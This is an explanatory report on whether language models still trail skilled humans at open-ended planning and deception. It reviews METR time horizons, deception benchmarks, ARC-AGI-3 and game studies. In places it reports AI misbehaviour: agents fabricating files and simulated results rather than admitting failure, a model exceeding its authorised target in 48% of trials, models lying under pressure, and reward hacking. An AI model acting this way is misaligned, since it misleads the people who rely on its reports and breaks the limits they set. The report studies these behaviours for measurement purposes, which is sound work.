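# Are Language Models Still Worse Than Skilled Humans at Open-Ended Planning and Deception?

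## What counts as open-ended planning, deception and a skilled human

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train them to predict how a text continues, then to follow instructions and solve problems. Increasingly, companies also run them as agents. Software calls the model in a loop and gives it tools to browse the web, write files or send messages.

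How much a language model could do without supervision, for good or ill, depends heavily on its ability to pursue a loosely defined goal over a long stretch of work and to make people believe false things. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers commonly held that models phrased lies well but planned them poorly, and that a skilled person was still well ahead at both planning and deception. The strongest models of late 2026 differ greatly from the ones that led to this view. Whether it still holds is hard to settle, partly because "planning", "deception" and "human level" each cover several different things.

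### Open-ended planning

Open-ended planning means choosing subgoals and revising them over a long task whose goal is loosely specified and whose success is hard to check quickly. Take a woman who takes over a failing café and wants it to do well. Nobody has told her what "well" means, so she has to choose her own subgoals, such as a new menu, shorter hours or another supplier, and drop the ones that turn out badly. Results take months, and even then she may not know whether the menu or the weather made the difference. A sudoku doesn't require this kind of planning, because the rules and grid give the solver everything needed and anyone can check a finished one in a minute.

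The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines a related term, autonomous planning, as the ability to "develop and execute multi-step strategies with little or no human guidance". This definition covers how long and independent the work is, but not how vague the goal is.

Much of the research on long tasks also leaves out vague goals. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, defines a task as a desired end state plus a criterion for checking that the agent has reached it. It measures a task's horizon by the number of decisions or actions required. The café is not a task by that definition, and an agent could do very well on long tasks without anybody learning much about how it handles a vague goal. The length of text a model can process is also easy to confuse with memory, since a model may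 be able to take in a very long text at once and still remember nothing from earlier sessions.

Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift from their original goal. These failures would matter in a café too. The agents lack what the survey calls coherence, meaning that actions at every step stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan.

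A verifiable task is one whose result somebody can check quickly and reliably, such as writing computer code that comes with tests. Verifiability affects training as much as testing, because in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A computer can score many attempts at code or mathematics, but not at choosing a new direction for research. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that work with less checkable results may not have seen the same speed-up.

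*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes humans. METR has since widened its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's own researchers scored the designs. No program could have done that scoring, so the result depends on the researchers' judgement as well as the model's.

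### Deception

Deception means causing another party to hold a false belief because this serves the deceiver's goal. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023), an early survey, uses almost the same definition, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The definition is about behaviour, and Park and colleagues framed it that way so that it can be applied without first settling whether a model literally has beliefs or wants anything. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), takes its definition from animal signalling theory, where inner intent is just as hard to establish. For example, a predatory firefly that copies another species' mating flash lures its prey whatever its mental state.

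Factual errors differ from deception because they serve no goal. A model that confidently gives the wrong date for a battle has produced what researchers call a hallucination, though on the page it looks exactly like a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by first eliciting what a model believes and then pressuring it to state the opposite. A false answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and as an error if it matches that belief. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest.

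*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the several kinds of pressure that the benchmark's more than 1,500 examples apply. Some test whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already produced, some whether it invents statistics, and some whether it writes disinformation on request. A request for disinformation is a doubtful test of lying, because the model is doing what someone asked. When a user asks for a villain's monologue and gets one, nobody is deceived. When a user asks for a fake news story and posts it as real, readers are deceived, but by the user, who has used the model to write the story. Such cases show what a model can write, but they are poor evidence of what it would do unasked. Bluffing in a hidden-role game such as Mafia, where some players conceal which side they are on, is deception even though everyone agreed to play, because the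 other players end up with false beliefs about who is on which side.

Persuasion is broader than deception and covers any use of communication to change beliefs or actions, honest or not. A doctor who uses accurate figures to talk a patient out of smoking is persuading but not deceiving. Deception doesn't require false statements, since a car dealer can deceive a buyer by mentioning only the true facts in favour of a bad car. Authors draw the line between persuasion and deception in different places. Park and colleagues list fraud and election tampering among the risks of deception, while *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts many such malicious uses under "persuasion and manipulation" and focuses its deception category on models that mislead their evaluators. A trial of AI-written scams may therefore appear under either heading.

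### Why a planned lie needs both abilities

Some deception takes hardly any planning. Flattering a user and repeating a popular misconception both count as deception under Park and colleagues' definition, for example. A fraudster who wants an accounts clerk to pay a false invoice has to plan more. He has to work out what the clerk already believes about the supplier, which false belief would make her pay, and what she can check. After that, whatever he says has to be consistent with what he has already told her. If he wrote on Monday that he was abroad, he cannot offer to drop by on Tuesday, and if she rings the real supplier, he needs a new story that fits the old one.

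In 1983, the psychologist Wimmer and a colleague pointed out that a deceiver makes another person's wrong belief a subgoal of their own plan, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The 1983 work also introduced the false-belief test, in which a child watches someone put an object in one place, sees it moved while that person is away, and has to say where the person will look for it.

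Language models had mixed early results on tests of this kind. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reached human level on established versions, but these had probably been in its training data. On a newly written set, it scored about ten percentage points below people. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, could solve a puzzle about a mislabelled bag but then fail when the bag was made transparent, so that the character could see what was inside. Other researchers later traced many such errors to gaps in knowledge about the physical world, and found that stating explicitly what a transparent bag implies removed a good share of them.

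Direct studies of deception pointed to some skill as well. Hagendorff found in 2024 that when a burglar in a scenario asked where the valuables were, GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the wrong room, which an older GPT-3 model failed to do. But the burglar asked only once, so the model didn't have to maintain the lie. In the game Hoodwinked, "killers" run on GPT-4 avoided being caught more often than those run on smaller models. Xu and colleagues built a system for the hidden-role game Werewolf that won as often as humans in the deceptive role, but it paired GPT-4 with a separate reward-based policy for choosing actions, so the result is hard to credit to the language model alone. These findings fit the view that models were better at wording lies than planning them, though none of the studies directly tested that view over days or weeks of contact with a real target.

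They also do not describe current systems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. These are verifiable tasks, so the scores do not establish how well the model would run a café or carry out a fraud. But they make a failure recorded with GPT-4 very weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

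### What a test measures

Studies of deception frequently measure only capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, or only propensity, which is how often it deceives unprompted. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents 200 tasks with sabotaged tools or impossible instructions to test whether they would admit failure. Agents guessed, simulated results, switched to other sources of information and fabricated files. Explicit instructions against deception and looser rules on answer format reduced this behavior substantially, but a significant portion remained. Because nobody had asked the agents to deceive, the study measures propensity. It is weak evidence of skill, since a supervisor might catch a fabricated file by opening it.

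The two can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI reports that on a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is the more capable model, so the drop cannot come from a loss of ability.

Capability depends partly on the scaffold, or harness, which is the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and instructions and restarts the work when something breaks. A published score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, and they count how to divide credit between the two among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

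Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, observes that readers often cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model was weak, the elicitation was poor or a safeguard interfered. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from false-belief testing, where a model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

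Psychologists distinguish between competence and performance. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and a competent student who freezes in an exam can perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers apply the distinction in both directions to people, but with models use it almost only to distrust good results. They have a point, because failing a fair test shows what a model did under one set of conditions, and better elicitation may raise the result. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also distort results.

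### The human baseline

A skilled human is someone selected for, trained in or paid for the task, as opposed to a randomly recruited participant. The human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task, because guesses about how well people perform tend to be generous. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to tests in which critics expect near-perfect scores from a model but excuse people's mistakes. Some comparisons don't measure people at all. For example, the human working times in *WeirdML Time Horizons* are a language model's predictions.

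Whether a model outperforms humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a model scores 70 on some task, randomly recruited people average 55, professionals average 72 and the best professional gets 90. The model is better than the average recruit, roughly level with the average professional and far below the best one. If its attempt costs five dollars and a professional's costs five hundred, an employer may accept the two-point gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on recommendations for human baselines by K. Wei and colleagues (2025), and notes that developers may report a score "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were, or may give no human comparison.

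Two studies from 2026 show how far apart the options lie.

| | *GAIN* | *TasteVal* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing whether to comply with a norm, deviate from it or escalate | Designing and interpreting AI experiments |
| People | Crowdworkers aged 23 or over with work experience | 24 researchers with directly related experience |
| Attempts | Seven people per scenario, 1,200 scenarios | At least two experts per task |
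| Preparation | The same instructions as the models | 4 to 16 paid hours of reading in the field |

*GAIN* (2026) is a benchmark of decisions in which a norm and a goal may conflict, and its baseline describes what working adults choose. *TasteVal* (2026) drew its experts from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. People and models had the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding agent to run experiments, but the people could not use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results. This restriction isolates human judgement, but it excludes experts who use AI for those steps, whom a model would often compete with in practice.

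Even "the best human attempt" depends on how many people try. If testers draw *n* experts at random from a pool, the best of them stands on average at the *n*/(*n* + 1) point of that pool, which is the 67th percentile for two people and the 91st for ten. A best-of-two standard therefore represents an expert who is good for the pool but some way below its best. Similarly, giving a model ten attempts and keeping the best overstates its typical performance.

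Test conditions can favor either the humans or the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how human participants often get practice trials and attention checks while the model gets only the question. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), a position paper rooted in cognitive science, cites earlier work on the need for carefully matched conditions and evidence that a task's incidental demands can hide a model's abilities.

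It also matters whether a model scores above or below the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a hypothetical example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence of that skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. The standard calls for evaluators to state whether they set such thresholds before running the test.

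The obstacle to collecting human data on long tasks is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Human data are therefore likely to be thinnest for the long, loosely defined work where the comparison matters most.

An alternative is to judge output against what an employer would accept. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the group's "employee standard". The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then the top models on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

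## Task length: how long a job AI agents can finish

In March 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured for any model was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This is evidence against the older view that agents fail at long jobs, but its strength depends on what kind of job METR sets and whom it times.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

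METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's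 estimate.

Models then attempt the same tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, each scored by a program. METR chooses a scaffold and fixes obvious problems on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on every task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the work.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to this decline:

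*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* · log₂(*H*/*t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the task's human time, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. When *t* equals *H*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds of success by exp(−*b*), so the larger *b* is, the faster the success rate falls as tasks get longer than *H*.

Two published horizons are enough to work out the slope, *b*. In February 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The 50% horizon is 13.8 times the 80% horizon, or 3.79 doublings. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so *b* is 1.39 / 3.79, or about 0.37. For a 40-hour task, log₂(14.5/40) is −1.46, so the formula gives a success rate of about 37%.

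The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On this curve, it finishes more than a third of week-long tasks but fails a fifth of one-hour tasks, a pattern an employer would not expect from a person. The model's horizon therefore depends heavily on the chosen success rate. It is nearly two working days at 50% and about an hour at 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

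A model with a 50% success rate overall can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Rerunning a failed task is therefore less useful than the 50% figure suggests.

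The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon may need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 27 hours.

### The trend up to November 2026

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
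| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR. Her figure for Opus 4.6 is lower than the February figure of 14.5 hours because METR had since corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

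Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. It has grown faster since 2023, doubling every 131 days on the January 2026 suite, and Kinniment and colleagues now estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Their suite adds harder tasks, some of which would take people far longer than any in the original suite. The 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks with checkable answers.

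*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is generous, because if success rates still fall as steeply with task length as they did for Opus 4.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on about 45% of 40-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about two hours.

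The new figure is below the trend in the table. The horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, little more than one doubling in nine months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have produced about 68 hours. The change of tasks and the very wide interval around the February figure probably explain much of the difference. When METR moved to the January suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, though the models were the same, so a growth rate is only meaningful within one suite.

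The update also compares models with people directly. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested. The goal of an optimization task is to improve a score, for example by making a program run faster, so METR can compare the quality of human and model results, not only whether they passed. This is better evidence about whether skilled people are still ahead than a horizon, which compares models with people only by how long tasks take people.

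An earlier test supported the same conclusion. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above the company's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this mainly on an optimization task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with information supplied by Anthropic. The task is named after a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. METR also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

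### Extrapolating to a month of work

A full-time month is about 167 working hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, public models would reach a one-month horizon in nine to ten months, around September 2027. It would take about eleven months at the 131-day doubling rate, and about a year and a half at the old seven-month rate.

Even then, the model would fail half of its month-long tasks. If its success rate fell with task length as Opus 4.6's does, reaching 80% on those tasks would take another 3.8 doublings of the time horizon, or well over a year. METR has found very similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons, so the gap between them shows no sign of closing soon.

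METR argues that the trend is exponential because, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also saw no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. But this evidence covers only tasks that METR has been able to test. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the past growth, but they argue that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI isn't guaranteed to stay the same for longer tasks.

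They already found that it breaks down between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. If difficulty also barely rises with length among tasks of several weeks, a modest improvement in the models could raise horizons sharply, but if it rises steeply there, horizons could grow slowly even while the models keep improving.

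Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to make such predictions even a year ahead. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The 27-hour horizon reported in November is close to her January forecast, but it was measured on different tasks, so we can't tell from it which view was better.

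### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely described, and a program can score them. Most professional work isn't like that, as METR acknowledges. It designed the tasks so that neither people nor models would need background knowledge, and it advises reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so METR thinks its task times probably overstate how long experts need, which would make the horizons too long as well.

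In the original 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features that separate real work from tidy test problems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. That is a fair complaint about how people read the chart, but Kwa and colleagues also found that models were improving at a similar rate on both halves. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without necessarily slowing its growth. Both findings concern models released by early 2025.

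Agents also scored substantially lower when METR, in later work, judged their output as a whole instead of relying on an automatic scorer. Code can pass its tests and still need a lot of repair before a colleague would accept it.

More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which looks at how the company's researchers use coding agents. Citing it, Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents completed 46% of real two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

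For a rough comparison, METR's formula converts a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks, using the slope of Opus 4.6, into a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) arrived at similar numbers from company data. Faisal gives them as nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI, both for 80% success. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher.

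Those ratios probably overstate the problem with METR's own measurements. Naam compared the company data with horizons estimated from a general index of AI capabilities, not with horizons METR had measured for the same models. The companies' mix of tasks also differs from METR's, and some of their tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Still, there is a large gap between a 50% horizon of about two hours on OpenAI's real work and one of 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks, and it fits Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

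### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Until November 2026, METR also had very few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The newsletter Understanding AI explained that this left METR without enough failures to establish an upper limit, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. METR itself called the suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

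A small suite may also be easy to train for. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original study took people between one and four hours, a range that mattered a great deal for the leading models of 2025. It is unclear exactly which 14 METR used, but public descriptions of the collection they mostly came from show that most of its tasks of 1.5 to 3.5 hours were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A developer could collect training data for these skills and raise its model's horizon without making the model better at long tasks in general. The article doesn't show that any company set out to do this, though OpenAI had said publicly that it was working on such skills.

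The human times are also flawed, because METR's average leaves out the professionals' failed attempts. If two of four engineers finish a task in three hours and the other two give up after eight, METR records a three-hour task, though it was evidently harder than that for the group as a whole. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's point about unfamiliar projects has the opposite effect and makes the models look worse.

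The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of handling uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But if the people timed were systematically faster or slower than the wider profession by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. This would make those tasks appear shorter than they should and could change the trend itself.

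The November suite partly solves the shortage of long tasks and the resulting problem of models reaching the top of the scale. It does much less to improve the human completion times, which Faisal describes as mostly estimates. The suite includes more open-ended work, but few tasks require judgement, and models still did worse than people on some of those, as Newsroom America reports. Even a 27-hour horizon, if measured on checkable tasks, does not answer the objection that the tasks are too tidy.

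### What long tasks require of a planner

METR's long tasks are supposed to be single pieces of work that can't easily be split among several people. The typical example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

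An agent that does this for the equivalent of three working days has to choose subgoals, notice when one has failed and keep its later decisions consistent with its earlier ones. These skills are a substantial part of open-ended planning. Losing track or declaring success too early, as Chen and colleagues describe, would ruin most such attempts, so the longer horizons are good evidence that the best models of late 2026 make these mistakes much less often than those of early 2025, at least in software.

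Running a café would still be harder in ways that METR's tasks don't capture. METR tells the agent what a finished job looks like, and a programmer can run the program after each change to see what happens. A café owner has neither advantage, and her customers and suppliers react to what she does. METR acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and kinds of success that a program can't score.

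The time a task takes humans may not measure its difficulty for models as well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the method to video understanding, where longer tasks were not reliably harder for models. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant work. METR did find comparable exponential growth in time horizons in several other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 27-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of minutes, or of weeks, at running a café.

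## Simulated businesses, strategy games and planning puzzles

Business owners are unlikely to let an agent run a real café for a year as a test. A simulation can cover that year in about an hour, and researchers can repeat it with every new model. It can also include difficulties that METR's tasks mostly lack: the effects of bad decisions may not appear for months, important facts stay hidden, and every choice changes what the agent can do later. But simulations are less realistic, because the designers decide in advance how the customers will behave.

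### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the job. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance is about 90%. With an accuracy of *p* per step, the success rate falls to one half after log(0.5)/log(*p*) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain in reliability that is hard to notice on a single step can therefore make an agent's time horizon ten times as long.

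Mistakes are usually easier to correct in real tasks. A programmer who mistypes a line, for example, gets an error message and fixes it. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of its steps but corrects 90% of them is as reliable over a long job as one that makes mistakes on 0.1% and corrects none, so checking can matter as much as getting things right the first time.

If ordinary errors are enough to make long tasks fail more often, a falling success rate doesn't prove that an agent plans badly. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to find out whether anything else is wrong. Their example is an agent that has to make four independent repairs to a program. When researchers give it one repair at a time, it succeeds 80% of the time, so compounding alone predicts that it will complete all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of attempts. If it actually manages 10%, something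 about the long run has made the work harder. Peng and colleagues call the mismatch the horizon residual:

residual = ln(expected success rate / observed success rate)

In the example, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent succeeds only about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero means compounding accounts for all the failures. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it caught its own mistakes.

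A positive residual could have several causes. The long record of earlier work may distract the model, its earlier edits may have damaged the program, or the model may have stopped working toward the goal. To identify the cause, researchers would have to rerun the task with one thing changed, for example with the earlier edits repaired.

Peng and colleagues did not calculate the residual for any real agent, and they found no published study that followed the whole procedure. ChainSWE, a coding benchmark they cite, comes fairly close. Its agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Almost half of their failures on later bugs were on ones they could fix from correct code. Human programmers also do worse when they build on their own earlier work,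 but Peng and colleagues give no matching figures for people.

### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

Games allow a more direct comparison, because people and models can play the same ones. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds whose rules the player has to discover. Some resemble arcade games, and others imitate things like plant growth. The player first explores for as long as they like, with no score. They are then asked either to fill in a hidden part of the picture, to notice when a rule has changed, or to reach a target arrangement. Only the last task is planning in the ordinary sense, but the other two test the knowledge a plan would depend on.

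The study compared 517 people recruited online with five models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Humans outperformed the models in every environment and on every type of task. People often explored by resetting a world to its starting state and repeating much the same moves, as someone would to check the effect of one small change. Claude 4 Sonnet never used reset in 31 of the 43 environments. The models also tended to stick to the rules they had inferred, even after noticing that what they saw in the test contradicted those rules.

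The scoring exaggerates the gap, though. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results. On problems marked simply right or wrong, humans get full marks if about five of the 20 succeed. If half the people solved each problem, the human score would be 100%, while a model of the same ability would score about 50%. Warrier and colleagues reasonably chose the 80th percentile because many online participants don't try very hard. But the resulting score doesn't correspond to any actual person, and the participants were not skilled humans.

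ARC-AGI-3 tests similar abilities, and its results are much more recent. Its players have to discover the goal as well as the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The best verified score was still only 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* followed in September, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December results.

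| Model | Results from | Standard setup | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the provider's adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it kept its reasoning and compressed long histories. People don't forget their thoughts after every move, so the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with humans, while the standard setup is fairer for comparing companies.

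The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the median for people who completed that level. A model scores 100% if it matches or beats that median on every level. With the adapter and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even when they could solve the games.

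The standard is higher than the average person's performance because the median excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. But the roughly 500 testers were members of the public, and ARC Prize did not select them for puzzle-solving ability. GPT-6 Astra therefore learns these games more efficiently than ordinary people, but how it compares with skilled players is unknown.

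GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest that it does this by building a working model of the game, which the 2025 systems had trouble doing in AutumnBench. It invented a shorthand for where the objects were, what each control did and which moves had to come next. A scaffold can lead a model to do some of the same work. Zeng and colleagues had the older Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Together the two models scored 99% on the public games, helped by a rule that let Fable 5 retry games where Opus 4.8 had done badly and kept the better score.

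In ARC-AGI-3's games, however, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a fixed goal.

### A board game that takes practice

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports a test of whether models improve with practice, as people usually do at a new job. The test uses part of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. People take two to four hours to play through this part once. Each model played it 10 or 30 times. It had the rulebook, was encouraged to take notes, and was told that only the last fifth of its games would count.

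GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no sign of learning. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than their predecessors from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Their tactics were poor. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round, and somebody playing at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so their days lasted fewer than eight rounds, compared with about 15 for an expert. They often pursued objectives before dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were wearing them down.

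The models also explored too little. Before each game the player builds a deck, and the strongest deck may score twice as much as the weakest. Since 24 of the 30 games are practice, a sensible player would try many kinds of deck. Epoch AI counts 32 basic types, but each model it tested played its most-used type in between half and all of its practice games. Newer models were no better. Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

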